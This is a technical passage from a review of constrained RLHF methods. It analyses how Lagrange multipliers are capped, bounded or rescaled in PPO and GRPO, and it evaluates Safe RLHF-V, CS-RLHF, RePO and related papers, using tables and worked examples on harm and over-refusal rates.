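J(π\*) is also unknown, but it cannot exceed the best value achievable without the limit. In the earlier example, the two answers have rewards of 5 and 2 and costs of 1 and −1, the limit is 0, β = 0.1, and the starting model gives each answer half the time. The best policy without the limit has J = 4.93. A policy that always gives the cautious answer has J = 1.93 and a margin of 1, so λ\* is at most 3, compared with its true value of 1.5.

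With a tight limit, even the safest available policy may have only a small margin. If J differs by 20 and m is 0.1, the bound is 200, which is too high to restrain the multiplier much. Calculating the bound also requires two reference policies, and each may take a training run to produce. So a cap can usually guard against a runaway multiplier, but reducing an ordinary overshoot of 34% requires a more accurate estimate of λ\* than developers usually have.

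While λ is at its cap, dual ascent has in effect stopped, and the policy trains on r − λ_max c with a fixed weight. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* deliberately uses such a constant weight whenever the cost exceeds its limit. The capped λ is no longer an estimate of the shadow price, although its flat curve can look like convergence. If the policy has fully adapted and is still over the limit, λ_max is only a lower bound on λ\*.

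The cost curve helps explain why λ is at its cap. If the cost is still falling, the policy may need more time. If the cost has levelled off above the limit, the developer can try raising the cap. A clear fall in cost then means that the old cap was too low, while little or no change suggests that the limit is infeasible or that the policy has almost stopped responding to λ. Biased cost scores can also keep λ at its cap when the true cost is within the limit, so it is worth checking some answers by hand before raising the cap very far.

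### Safe RLHF-V

*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) introduced a cap for models that take both images and text. The team found training highly unstable and had trouble telling whether the preference data, the settings or the constrained objective was the cause. They report that plain multiplier updates could make the model collapse. Their remedy, which they call a budget bound, is the projection rule given at the start of this section.

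The paper gives no value for the cap, only its purpose, which is to keep λ from becoming too large. Its appendix gives a different update, Safe RLHF's logarithmic rule with no upper bound. Anyone reproducing the method would have to guess the cap and decide which rule to use.

The paper's λ curve has three phases. The starting model exceeds the cost limit, so λ quickly rises to the cap and stays there while unsafe answers become less common. λ, reward and cost then oscillate together, with the cost near its limit. Finally, reward and cost level off, and λ declines to zero.

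The middle phase shows that the cap did not prevent oscillation. The last phase is harder to interpret because λ would fall in two different cases. It would settle at zero if the trained model stayed within the limit without a penalty, which fits the researchers' description of the phase as convergence. As with the Safe RLHF curve, it would also fall during the over-cautious half of a cycle. Only a longer run could distinguish the two.

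The ablation used Qwen2-VL-7B and compared fixed multipliers with adaptive ones that started from the same range of values. Helpfulness and safety depended strongly on the value of the fixed multiplier, and extreme values produced illogical answers or gibberish. With an adaptive multiplier, the win rates for both helpfulness and safety stayed near 70% regardless of the starting value.

This is evidence for adapting λ but not for capping it, because the paper shows no adaptive run without the cap. The gibberish at extreme fixed values does suggest that the size of λ can damage a model even without oscillation. A cap would protect against that if the damage occurred at high values.

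In the main evaluation, GPT-4o compared each trained model's answers with those of its starting model, so a score of 50% means no change. The averages in the table give equal weight to the five benchmarks, including the paper's own BeaverTails-V.

| Starting model | Safety, BeaverTails-V | Helpfulness, BeaverTails-V | Safety, average | Helpfulness, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llava-1.5-7B | 57.9% | 77.0% | 67.6% | 75.3% |
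| Qwen2-VL-7B | 68.9% | 72.0% | 70.7% | 72.9% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 58.0% | 63.0% | 66.7% | 67.1% |

All three models improved on both measures. The paper's reported gains of 34.2% in safety and 34.3% in helpfulness appear to be relative to the 50% baseline, since a win rate of 67.1% is about 34% higher than 50%. The improvements also reflect new preference data and new reward and cost models, so they do not measure the effect of the cap alone.

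Under the grading instructions, a bare refusal scored zero for helpfulness and zero on a harmlessness scale from −3 to 3, while refusals that explained the danger scored higher. A model that gave only one-line refusals would therefore have scored poorly. The paper does not separately measure refusals of harmless requests.

### Smooth bounds and clipping

A smooth function can also keep a multiplier within bounds. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) uses constraints to combine several reward models, each measuring a different aspect of quality. Beyond some score, a reward model is no longer a reliable guide, and raising the score further can make the answers worse. The paper therefore treats the weights of the reward models as Lagrange multipliers and adjusts them to keep each score within its useful range.

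One version of the method requires each score to hit a target exactly while the model stays close to its starting point. A multiplier μ can then be negative, which pushes a score back down after it passes the target. Training adjusts a variable u, and μ = tanh(u) keeps the multiplier between −1 and 1.

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, reimplemented this version as a baseline for their method, which steers a model away from answers unlike the reward model's training data. Their runs had few training steps because the batches were large. They report that tanh kept the multipliers high for too long after the constraints were met, and low for too long after the constraints were violated. They replaced tanh with clipping between −1 and 1.

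The derivative of tanh explains the delay:

$$\frac{d\mu}{du} = 1-\tanh^2(u) = 1-\mu^2 .$$

At μ = 0 a small change in u changes μ by the same amount, but at μ = 0.99 it changes μ by only 2% as much. If the code also calculates the gradient for u through the tanh, the derivative enters twice, as λ does in Safe RLHF's logarithmic update:

$$\Delta u = \eta(1-\mu^2)g, \qquad \Delta\mu \approx \eta(1-\mu^2)^2 g .$$

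μ then moves about 2,500 times more slowly at 0.99 than at 0. The table shows how long each rule takes to lower μ from 0.99 to 0.5 with η = 0.05 and a constant g of −1.

| Rule | Updates needed |
|---|---|
| Clip μ after each update | 10 |
| tanh, with u changing by ηg | 42 |
| tanh, with the gradient calculated through it | about 510 |

If u changes by ηg, it can also wind up, because u itself is unbounded. A multiplier stuck near its upper bound for 510 updates would stay there longer than the entire published Safe RLHF curve, which covers 300 steps. In a much longer run the delay might not matter, which could explain why the original method was usable. The same problem affects any smooth bound that flattens near its ends, including a sigmoid between 0 and λ_max. Clipping the stored multiplier after each update avoids it, because clipping has no such flat region. If the clip is inside the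 loss instead, its derivative is zero outside the interval, so a multiplier that has passed the bound receives no gradient to bring it back.

Dai, Chen and colleagues present the change as an implementation detail and do not compare the two versions. Clipping may have removed the delay at the bounds, but the constrained baseline that used it still had the least stable answer lengths of all the methods they plotted.

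The way this method uses μ is another possible source of instability. With a single reward model, it combines the advantages as

$$A = (1-\mu)A_{\mathrm{KL}} + \mu A_r ,$$

where A_KL favours staying close to the starting model and A_r favours a higher reward score. What matters to the policy is the ratio μ/(1 − μ), which is 9 at μ = 0.9 and 99 at μ = 0.99. At μ = 1 the pull towards the starting model disappears, and with it the damping that a KL penalty provides. A bound of 1 on μ is therefore no cap on the price of the constraint. Softmax-normalised multipliers also bound each weight without bounding the ratio between weights.

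### A test on a 70-million-parameter model

*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds its multiplier because its theory requires a closed and bounded set. Its language-model experiment fine-tuned Pythia-70m with PPO on a 10,000-example Safe RLHF dataset, with a cost limit of 0. The code clips λ between 0 and a maximum that the paper does not give.

Before each policy update, the algorithm makes ten dual steps of size 0.5, all using the same estimate of the average cost. Unless λ hits a bound, these amount to one step of size 5, 100 times the step in the worked example. A standard error of 0.35 in the measured cost would alone move λ by about 1.75. If the cap is small, λ may therefore jump between zero and the cap much of the time.

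The paper reports one curve for this experiment, averaged over five random seeds, in which the combined objective, −E[r] + λ(E[c] − d), falls and then levels off. Since that objective mixes reward, cost and λ, a flat curve does not show that λ has settled or that the model meets the cost limit d. The paper does not plot λ or the average cost separately, or compare different caps.

The convergence theorem does not apply to the experiment either. It requires an objective that is strongly concave in the multiplier λ (curving downward by at least a fixed amount), but the Lagrangian of constrained RLHF is linear in λ.

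Pythia-70m has about a hundredth as many parameters as Alpaca-7B, and the experiment ran on a single consumer graphics card. A model this small can rarely answer difficult requests competently, whether harmful or harmless, so it has little helpfulness to lose by refusing and few detailed harmful answers to suppress. The test therefore provides very little evidence about how a cap would affect the swings between unsafe and over-cautious behaviour in a capable model.

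## Reward and cost scaling in PPO and GRPO

The multiplier λ sets how much reward is subtracted per unit of cost, so a value of 2 is a heavy penalty if rewards range from 0 to 1 and a light one if they range from −50 to 50. Some training algorithms also rescale the scores during training, which changes how strongly a given λ penalizes cost.

### Why a given λ has no fixed meaning

Suppose a developer multiplies every reward by ten. In the earlier two-answer example, the full answer then has a reward of 50 and the cautious one 20, while their costs stay at 1 and −1. The two answers now tie at λ = 15 instead of 1.5. If the developer also multiplies the KL coefficient by ten, the best policy stays the same and λ\* is exactly ten times larger.

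The dual step size η is the change in λ per unit of violation, so its units are reward per cost squared. To keep the training dynamics the same, η must therefore be ten times larger if rewards grow tenfold, and a hundred times smaller if costs grow tenfold. The table shows the effect of leaving η at 0.05 in the worked example of the lag model.

| Rewards and KL coefficient | λ\* | Cost sensitivity s | Result with η = 0.05 |
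|---|---|---|---|
| Divided by 10 | 0.1 | 20 | swings never shrink |
| Unchanged | 1 | 2 | each half-swing is 34% of the last |
| Multiplied by 10 | 10 | 0.2 | no oscillation, but violations must add up to 200 before λ reaches λ\* |

These results assume that the policy response rate stays at 0.05. That is roughly true with the Adam optimiser because its steps depend little on the overall size of the gradient.

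Two reward models can rank answers identically but differ tenfold in scale. Safe RLHF trains new reward and cost models in every round, so the same λ may weight cost differently relative to reward each time. Stooke and colleagues note that the balance between reward and cost can also change considerably within a single run.

### Scaling by gradient norms

Their remedy rescales the cost gradient at every update so that it is as long as the reward gradient. With u = λ/(1 + λ), the policy follows

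$$(1-u)\,\nabla J_R - u\,b\,\nabla J_C, \qquad b=\frac{\|\nabla J_R\|}{\|\nabla J_C\|},$$

where J_R and J_C are the expected reward and cost. At λ = 1, reward and cost pull equally hard. When the limit binds at the optimum, the two gradients point in the same direction and must cancel, which happens at exactly λ = 1. A developer can therefore start λ at 1 without knowing the scale of the rewards.

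Stooke and colleagues tested this on PointGoal1 with a cost limit of 25, multiplying the rewards by 0.1, 1 and 10. They used PI control with K_I = 0.001 and K_P = 0.1. Without rescaling, the three runs behaved very differently, and λ had not converged by the end of the run at the largest reward scale. With rescaling, the curves for cost, return and λ were nearly identical. Tests with plain dual ascent, including on the four-legged Doggo robot, gave similar results.

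Measuring the effects of reward and cost by how far each would move the policy in KL divergence also worked, but the learning dynamics were less uniform than with gradient norms.

All of these tests used simulated robots and changed only the reward scale. The violation used to update λ is still in units of cost, so multiplying costs by ten would make λ move ten times faster. Dividing the violation by a typical cost would remove this dependence on cost scale.

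In RLHF, the reward gradient in the ratio should include the KL penalty, because the penalty also helps balance the cost at the optimum. In a small batch, sampling noise may account for most of the length of both gradients. Their ratio then mostly reflects the spread of the reward scores relative to the spread of the cost scores, much as if the code had standardised the two.

### How GRPO changes the weight of λ

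GRPO standardises scores by default. It samples a group of answers to one prompt, subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage, which GRPO uses in PPO's clipped objective. The KL penalty is usually a separate term, so the division doesn't affect it. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) notes that researchers have repeatedly found that the division stabilises training and improves sample efficiency.

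With a cost limit, the code can either standardise the combined score r − λc or standardise reward and cost separately and then combine them.

| Answer | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful and harmful | 5 | 1 |
| Helpful and safe | 5 | 0 |
| Unhelpful and harmful | 1 | 1 |
| Unhelpful and safe | 1 | 0 |

The rewards have a standard deviation of 2, and the costs have a standard deviation of 0.5. The two are uncorrelated here, so the combined score has a standard deviation of √(4 + λ²/4). The next table shows how much advantage an answer gains by being helpful and loses by being harmful.

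| λ | Without division: gain / loss | Combined score standardised: gain / loss | Standardised separately: gain / loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 / 1 | 1.94 / 0.49 | 2 / 2 |
| 4 | 4 / 4 | 1.41 / 1.41 | 2 / 8 |
| 16 | 4 / 16 | 0.49 / 1.94 | 2 / 32 |

When GRPO standardises the combined score, raising λ from 1 to 16 makes the pressure against harm only four times stronger and the pressure towards helpfulness four times weaker. Within this one group, dividing by the standard deviation changes only the overall strength of the update, so the ratio of loss to gain is still λ/4, as the Lagrangian requires.

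The distortion appears when training adds up groups with different spreads. Suppose that on a second prompt all four answers have the same reward and their costs are again 1, 0, 1 and 0. The combined scores then differ only by λ, and their standard deviation is λ/2. Dividing by it puts the harmful answers 2 points of advantage below the harmless ones at any positive λ, so a multiplier of 0.01 has the same effect on this prompt as a multiplier of 100. The multiplier may therefore keep rising without making the model safer.

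Separate standardisation lets λ act on both prompts, but it also magnifies trivial differences. If the answers to a harmless question have costs of −5.0 and −5.1 in equal numbers, the higher-cost answers score 2λ lower than the others, the same gap as between equal numbers of safe and harmful answers. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the gap would be 0.1λ. If refusals have slightly lower costs than useful replies, this could encourage over-refusal. Costs that are either 0 or 1 avoid the problem.

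A third option, used in a variant called Dr. GRPO, is to subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) show in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* that this preserves the gradient of the Lagrangian up to a constant factor (three quarters for groups of four), whereas dividing by the standard deviation does not.

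Lamb and colleagues train language-model agents to complete tasks within a budget of tokens, tool calls or steps, and a multiplier sets the penalty for exceeding it. If every attempt in a group exceeds the budget, all of them receive the same penalty, and subtracting the group mean cancels it, however large it is. The multiplier can then keep rising while the agent learns nothing from the penalty. One of their methods adds a penalty that grows with the size of the overrun, so that the attempts still differ. They also cap the multiplier, so they do not claim that training always reaches the permitted rate of overruns.

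### Constrained GRPO

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, analyse the effect of standardising the combined score. Their weights on the reward and the constraints always add up to one:

$$\lambda_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_R}+\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad \lambda_R = 1-\sum_k\lambda_k .$$

Training adjusts the numbers z. With one constraint, the multiplier on cost relative to reward is the ratio of the two weights, e^{z_C − z_R}. One experiment used Adam to update z, so the multiplier's speed depended little on the scale of the cost. But Adam normally includes momentum, which reduces damping when applied to a multiplier.

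Standardising the combined score gives each standardised component an effective weight of λ_kσ_k/σ_S, where σ_k is the component's standard deviation within the group and σ_S is that of the combined score. Since σ_S depends on every multiplier, changing one multiplier changes all the effective weights. Girgis and colleagues fix this by standardising each component separately, which makes the effective weight λ_k. They acknowledge that the result no longer follows the original Lagrangian exactly, so the final λ is not the shadow price in the original units.

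They first compared the two methods in a small grid world where an agent had to reach a goal, with limits of 1% on stepping on lava and on running low on battery. When they standardised the combined score, both rates fell almost to zero early in training and stayed there, even though the learned multipliers were small. With fixed weights, a lava weight of just 0.01 had nearly the same effect. This may be because the agent earns a reward only at the goal, so if all eight attempts from one starting point succeed, or all fail, the costs alone determine the advantages, as in the second prompt above. Separate standardisation let the rates rise towards their limits and gave more consistent results over five random seeds.

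The other two tasks used language models. In one, a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model learned to plan driving routes, with targets of 99% for avoiding collisions, staying in the drivable area and driving in the right direction. In the other, models of three sizes solved school mathematics problems, with short answers as the objective and correctness and format as constraints. The table gives an overall driving score, from 0 to 1, and the share of mathematics answers that were correct.

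| Training | Driving, real scenes | Driving, synthetic scenes | Maths, 1.5B | Maths, 3B | Maths, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with multipliers | 0.737 | 0.536 | 60.4% | 64.2% | 89.1% |
| GRPO, combined score standardised | 0.743 | 0.436 | 64.0% | 75.1% | 73.1% |
| GRPO, standardised separately | 0.774 | 0.516 | 71.2% | 80.2% | 88.7% |

Separate standardisation beat the combined version in every column, but PPO had the best result in two of them. The 7B comparison is partly a trade-off, since the more accurate model's answers were about twice as long.

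In the driving runs with the combined score, the multiplier for staying on the drivable area rose almost to its maximum, but compliance never reached the target. With separate standardisation, compliance improved within about 1,000 steps, and the collision multiplier rose sharply around step 2,500, when collisions became the larger problem. On the real test scenes, the version with separate standardisation stayed on the drivable area only 92.8% of the time.

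*Faithful GRPO* (2026) standardises the reward and cost signals separately in visual reasoning tasks. The paper notes that, with fixed multipliers, this prevents the signals from cancelling but cannot enforce a threshold. The method then standardises the combined advantage, which brings back a shared denominator. None of these experiments limited harmfulness.

### Calibrated limits on a vision-language model

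Han did limit harmfulness, using GRPO on a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model. The reward for a harmful prompt was one minus the estimated probability p that the answer gave harmful help. With a multiplier, the full score is 1 − (1 + λ)p. Standardising this score within a group cancels the factor 1 + λ, as on the second prompt above.

In a comparison of four ways to calculate the advantage, each run had a 10% limit on harmful answers and a 10% limit on over-refusal. The table shows the share of answers to held-out prompts that were harmful, with one run per cell.

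| Advantage | Without limits | With calibrated limits |
|---|---|---|
| Combined score, standardised within each group | 8.0% | 10.6% |
| Combined score, standardised across the batch | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| No division | 13.3% | 7.1% |
| Reward and cost standardised separately | 8.0% | 5.0% |

Over three seeds of the group-standardised version, λ rose to between 3.2 and 4.7, but harm averaged 10.2%, no better than the 8.9% without limits. Standardising across the batch keeps λ in the formula, but a larger λ shrinks the advantages on benign prompts instead of strengthening those on harmful ones. Skipping the division by the standard deviation made the limits effective, although the model trained this way without limits was also the most harmful. Over three seeds, separate standardisation reduced harm further than skipping the division (4.8% against 6.1%), but moved the policy about twice as far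 from its starting point in KL divergence.

Han calibrated the probabilities in the penalty and the multiplier update with an isotonic map, a step-shaped function that never decreases. Han used the raw probabilities in the base reward because the flat parts of the map give different answers the same score. In one comparison, also applying the map to the base reward raised held-out harm from 5.7% to 7.0%.

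Han then used Jev, a commercial model that estimates probabilities for yes-or-no questions, as the scorer and distorted its probabilities without changing their order. Raising each probability to the power 0.3, which inflates it, made the harm and refusal multipliers rise steadily to their cap of 10 in all three seeds. When the probabilities were cubed, which shrinks them, λ stayed below 0.6 and then returned to zero, and held-out harm was no lower than without limits. Biased scores can therefore make a limit ineffective as well as cause the steady climb described earlier.

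Another set of runs varied the harm limit, with no division in the advantage. These runs used Jev's probabilities without correction because the probabilities understated harm by only about 3 percentage points on average. The dual step size was 0.5 and training lasted 80 steps. The third column is the average estimate over the last 15 steps.

| Harm limit or multiplier | Path of λ | Estimated harm in training | Held-out harm |
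|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | zero | 23% | 12.2% |
| 20% | peaked at 0.98, zero from step 53 | 15% | 12.0% |
| 10% | rose to 2.0, fell to about 1.4 | 12% | 7.6% |
| 5% | still rising at step 80, near 3.8 | 9% | 6.5% |
| λ fixed at 2 | constant | 9% | 8.1% |
| λ fixed at 1.42 | constant | not reported | 12.0% |

Over-refusal was between 2% and 4% under all three limits. In the run with the 10% limit, λ peaked at 2 and ended at 1.42. Fixing λ at 2 gave a level of harm statistically indistinguishable from that run's, but with λ fixed at 1.42, harm was no lower than without a limit. Han concludes that only the path of λ during training shows which fixed weight works.

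A simpler explanation is that the model at step 80 reflects every λ it trained under. In the 10% run, λ averaged 1.60, higher than 1.42. The result could also be due to chance, because held-out harm ranged from 5.1% to 9.8% across three runs with this limit. A fixed weight of 2 also worked less well in the earlier run with the 4-billion-parameter scorer, as expected if λ has no fixed meaning.

λ does not complete a full cycle in any run. The run with a 10% harm limit comes closest, because λ rose and then fell. Its estimated harm averaged 12% over the last 15 steps, 2 points above the limit. If that was the smoothed estimate used in the update, λ must have risen again by about 0.15 at the end. But with about 12 harmful-prompt answers per step, a 15-step average has a standard error of roughly 2 points, so noise could explain the second rise.

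The 20% run is also ambiguous. λ can stay at zero only if the model remains under 20% without a penalty, yet the run without a limit ended at 23%. If training had continued, harm might have risen above 20% again and pushed λ back up.

Estimated harm fell from 23% without a limit to 9% with λ fixed at 2, so the cost sensitivity is about 0.07 per unit of λ. With a dual step of 0.5, the lag model then gives a rough minimum cycle length of about 170 steps, and 80 steps cover less than half of that. If the policy had not fully adapted by step 80, the true sensitivity is higher, but even at 0.14 a cycle would take more than 80 steps.

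These runs can therefore show whether λ responds to violations and affects the policy, but not whether λ would keep oscillating. Han also reports that the 5% run settles if training lasts 120 steps. This is encouraging, but 120 steps may still be less than one cycle.

The reward also makes oscillation less likely because it is already higher for safe answers to harmful prompts, so lowering λ only weakens the pressure towards safety. In ordinary constrained RLHF, the reward is often higher for complying with a harmful request, so harm is more likely to return when λ falls.

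### Telling a cycle from convergence

The most useful plot puts the unsmoothed violation on the horizontal axis and λ on the vertical axis, with one point per dual update. The points spiral in to a point of zero violation if the run converges to a binding limit, and trace loops of roughly constant size if it keeps cycling. The loops run anticlockwise because λ rises when the violation is positive and falls when it is negative.

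The same data plotted over time show the quarter-cycle lag between the violation and λ. This lag does not prove that λ causes the swings, because λ lags in the same way behind slow changes in cost caused by the order of the prompts. To test whether it does, a developer can restart from a checkpoint with λ frozen and the same sequence of prompts. If the swings in cost stop, λ was causing them.

The logs should also include the spread of the reward and cost parts of the advantage after any standardisation, and the share of groups whose answers differ in cost. These numbers help interpret curves that look alike.

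| λ | Measured cost | Likely explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Steady and positive | on the limit | convergence, or a cycle much longer than the run |
| Zero | below the limit | a slack limit, or the low point of a cycle |
| Rising | flat and above the limit | standardisation cancels λ, answers no longer differ in cost, the limit is infeasible, or the cost scores are biased |
| Swinging regularly | swinging a quarter-cycle earlier | a cycle, if freezing λ stops it |

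The run should last at least two or three periods of λ's oscillation after the initial rise, so that the developer can compare successive peaks. In the worked example, where the period is 93 updates, this is about 200 to 300 updates. Peaks that shrink towards the noise level indicate convergence. The developer can estimate the period by doubling the time from a peak of λ to the next trough. If λ has not yet turned twice, the period formula from the lag model gives a rough value.

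λ and the cost score show only indirectly how the model behaves, so a developer should also measure how often it gives harmful answers and how often it refuses harmless requests. These measurements should be made at several checkpoints, using the same held-out prompts and sampling settings and a judge that was not used in training. In a cycle, harmful answers should become more common as refusals become less common, and vice versa.

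The checkpoints need to be closer together than the length of a cycle. With a period of 93 updates, saving every 100 updates would catch almost the same point in the cycle each time and make the swings nearly invisible, whereas saving every 10 to 15 would show them clearly. Each checkpoint also needs to be tested on enough prompts. A refusal rate of 4% measured on 100 prompts has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so a change from 2% to 4% between two checkpoints could easily be chance.

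## Fixed penalties, one-shot multipliers and rare dual updates

With PID control, optimistic updates or caps, λ still reacts to the violation while the policy is adapting. Without that reaction, the lag model does not cycle. If λ is held at λ\*, a violation of 1 shrinks to 0.05 in 60 updates without the cost ever crossing the limit, whereas dual ascent from the same start pushes λ 0.47 too high. But if the fixed λ is wrong by e, the average cost ends up s·e away from the limit, and nothing corrects it. Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by using a penalty whose exact size matters less, calculating λ\* before training, or changing λ only after the policy has settled.

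### A constant penalty on violations

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* proposes a method called CS-RLHF, which replaces the multiplier with a constant weight w and penalises only a positive violation:

$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi) - w\,\max(0,\,g(\pi)).$$

Here J is the expected reward minus the KL penalty. The fixed penalty is the same as the one a capped multiplier imposes at its cap, but it applies in full as soon as the cost exceeds the limit.

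Penalties of this kind are called exact because a finite weight is enough to enforce the limit. At a saddle point, J(π) − λ\*g(π) is at most J(π\*) for every policy π. Since g is never larger than max(0, g), it follows that

$$J(\pi) - w\max(0,g) \;\le\; J(\pi^*) - (w-\lambda^*)\max(0,g).$$

If w is greater than λ\*, every policy over the limit scores worse than π\*, so π\* is the best policy. In the earlier two-answer example, where λ\* is 1.5, weights of 2 and 10 lead to the same optimum. An ordinary fixed weight of 2 on cost would instead make the model give the cautious answer almost every time. A developer using the rectified penalty therefore needs only an upper bound on λ\*, if a saddle point exists.

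The CS-RLHF abstract claims guaranteed feasibility, but the paper proves a weaker result. If rewards are at most R_max in size and the penalty weight w is at least R_max/ε, the best penalised policy exceeds the limit by at most ε and earns at least as much reward as the constrained optimum. Using this theorem to guarantee zero violation would require an infinite weight. The proof also assumes that the constrained optimum has a non-negative expected reward. If rewards can be negative, the condition becomes w ≥ 2R_max/ε. With rewards of up to 10 in size and w = 30, ε would be 0.67. CS-RLHF's costs lie between 0 and 1, so no policy could exceed a limit of 0.5 by that much anyway. The researchers chose a moderate w by trying several values rather than by using the theorem.

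The CS-RLHF paper objects that the Lagrangian method guarantees safety only on average over training, makes training unstable, and requires tuning λ for individual prompts. The first objection applies to standard dual ascent, but Li and colleagues and Lu and colleagues prove, under their own assumptions, that the final policy converges with other running multipliers. The last objection is wrong when the limit is on average cost, because that needs only one λ for all prompts. CS-RLHF also limits only the average cost, as the paper acknowledges, so it offers no stronger guarantee about any single answer.

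CS-RLHF also has a new cost model, trained on answers labelled safe or unsafe instead of on comparisons. An ablation separated the effects of the two changes, and human evaluators judged one answer per prompt.

| Cost model | Training objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Lagrangian | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | constant penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| CS-RLHF | Lagrangian | 75.3% | 65.6% |
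| CS-RLHF | constant penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% |

The constant penalty raised the share of safe answers by 6 percentage points with the old cost model and by 18 with the new one. This is direct evidence for the constant penalty on a language model, but the ablation does not report how λ changed during training, so it cannot show that less oscillation caused the gain. The prompts also came from the researchers' own evaluation set, which contains many jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). In a separate comparison on 1,172 prompts, human judges gave CS-RLHF a win rate over Safe RLHF of 54% for helpfulness and 59% for harmlessness.

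In the paper's test on 1,000 examples from the Safe RLHF test data, the Safe RLHF cost model labelled 422 of 466 safe answers as unsafe, and its overall accuracy was 58%. This is surprisingly low, given that Dai and colleagues reported between 85% and 96%. A different model version or threshold might explain the gap, and either could also have weakened the baseline in the ablation.

### Chattering at the limit

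The training rule multiplies the cost gradient by w when the average cost is over the limit and by zero otherwise. A policy that stays exactly on the limit needs a weight of λ\*, which the switch cannot supply. It can only alternate between too much pressure and none, a behaviour that control engineers call chattering. In the lag model, the violation follows

$$g' = \begin{cases}(1-a)\,g - as\,(w-\lambda^*) & \text{if } g>0\\ (1-a)\,g + as\,\lambda^* & \text{if } g\le 0.\end{cases}$$

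With a = 0.05, s = 2 and λ\* = 1, the long-run behaviour depends on w as follows.

| Penalty weight w | Range of the violation | Average violation | Length of a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | no cycle |
| 2 | −0.05 to 0.05 | 0 | 2 updates |
| 10 | −0.90 to 0.10 | −0.4 | 8 or 9 updates |
| 30 | −2.82 to 0.09 | −1.2 | 19 updates |

A moderate excess over λ\* works very well here. When the model starts at the limit, the violation never exceeds 0.1, compared with 0.94 under dual ascent, because the penalty does not have to build up. A smaller policy learning rate also narrows the chattering. With a large w, however, a single update can push the model far below the limit, and it then drifts back over many updates without a penalty. PPO's clipping and the Adam optimiser would probably make these jumps smaller than in the table.

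Noise in the measured cost can make the model over-cautious even if each policy step is tiny. With a standard error of 0.35, the penalty sometimes switches on when the true cost is below the limit. The average cost then settles about 0.4 below the limit at w = 10 and 0.6 below it at w = 30.

The paper's own test of w shows a similar loss. A weight that varied between 3 and 10 made nearly half of the unsafe answers to jailbreak prompts safe, according to the CS-RLHF cost model. A fixed weight of 30 made every plotted answer safe, but many had low helpfulness scores. In theory, any weight above λ\* gives the same best policy, so the loss must have come from the training. Chattering and noise are both plausible causes, but the paper shows only the final scores, not the cost during training.

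### Rectified Policy Optimization

Peng and colleagues designed Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO) to prevent safety compensation, in which very safe answers offset harmful ones in the average cost. RePO applies max(0, ·) to the cost of each answer, rather than to the average violation as CS-RLHF does, so the penalty is λE[max(0, c)]. For a fixed λ, this is ordinary RLHF with the score r − λ max(0, c). The penalty on an answer depends only on that answer's cost, so it doesn't chatter by switching on and off as the average crosses the limit.

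At each step, RePO divides the batch into safe and unsafe answers. Safe answers contribute only the reward objective L_r. Unsafe answers contribute (L_r − λL_c)/(1 + λ), where L_c is the cost objective. The code then updates λ:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \min\big(\lambda_{\max},\; \lambda + \alpha\,\overline{\max(0,c)}\big),$$

where the bar denotes the average over the batch. λ can only rise, so it cannot oscillate. But it also cannot recover from a value that is too high.

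This rule's target is zero unsafe answers. A language model gives every possible answer some probability, so the average positive cost never reaches zero, and λ would grow without bound if it had no cap. In a long enough run, RePO therefore becomes a fixed penalty with weight λ_max. For Alpaca-7B, λ started at 1 with a cap of 15 and α = 0.1. The starting model's average cost was 6.24, and at that level λ would reach the cap in 23 updates or fewer. The training code also multiplied the reward objective by 0.1, so at the cap one unit of cost counted as much as 150 units of reward.

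RePO's update does not exactly follow the gradient of the stated penalty. Suppose almost every answer to a prompt has a cost of 3, and the value function correctly predicts 3. An unsafe answer with that cost then has a cost advantage of zero, so the penalty does not discourage it. If the model produces a safe answer, RePO gives it no credit for being safe, whereas the exact gradient would strongly favour it.

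The results were still better than Safe RLHF's. The table's reward and cost columns use the learned models from training, and the last column gives GPT-4o's judgments on mostly different prompts.

| Starting model and method | Change in reward | Average cost | Cost at or below zero | Safe according to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
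| Llama-3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

Average reward rose under RePO despite the heavy penalty, perhaps partly because a safe answer gains nothing from becoming even more cautious. That would also reduce the incentive to refuse harmless requests, as long as the cost model scores the helpful reply as safe. The paper did not measure over-refusal.

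Peng and colleagues treat the comparison as an ablation of the rectification, but other settings differed too. For Alpaca-7B, they used a published Safe RLHF model without retraining it. They trained the Llama-3.2-3B baseline themselves, but with a policy learning rate 60% lower than RePO's, and they list no reward scaling for it. They also kept that baseline's λ between 1 and 80. Safe RLHF's own rule allows λ to fall below 1, so the comparison provides little evidence about a multiplier that oscillates freely.

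### Computing the multiplier before training

The rectified penalty tolerates a weight that is too high. One-shot methods instead calculate λ\* itself. They rely on the closed-form policy π_λ, which is the starting model with its probabilities tilted towards high values of r − λc. Substituting π_λ into the Lagrangian removes the policy and leaves a function of λ alone, the dual function:

$$D(\lambda) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\, e^{(r(x,y)-\lambda c(x,y))/\beta}\Big] + \lambda d .$$

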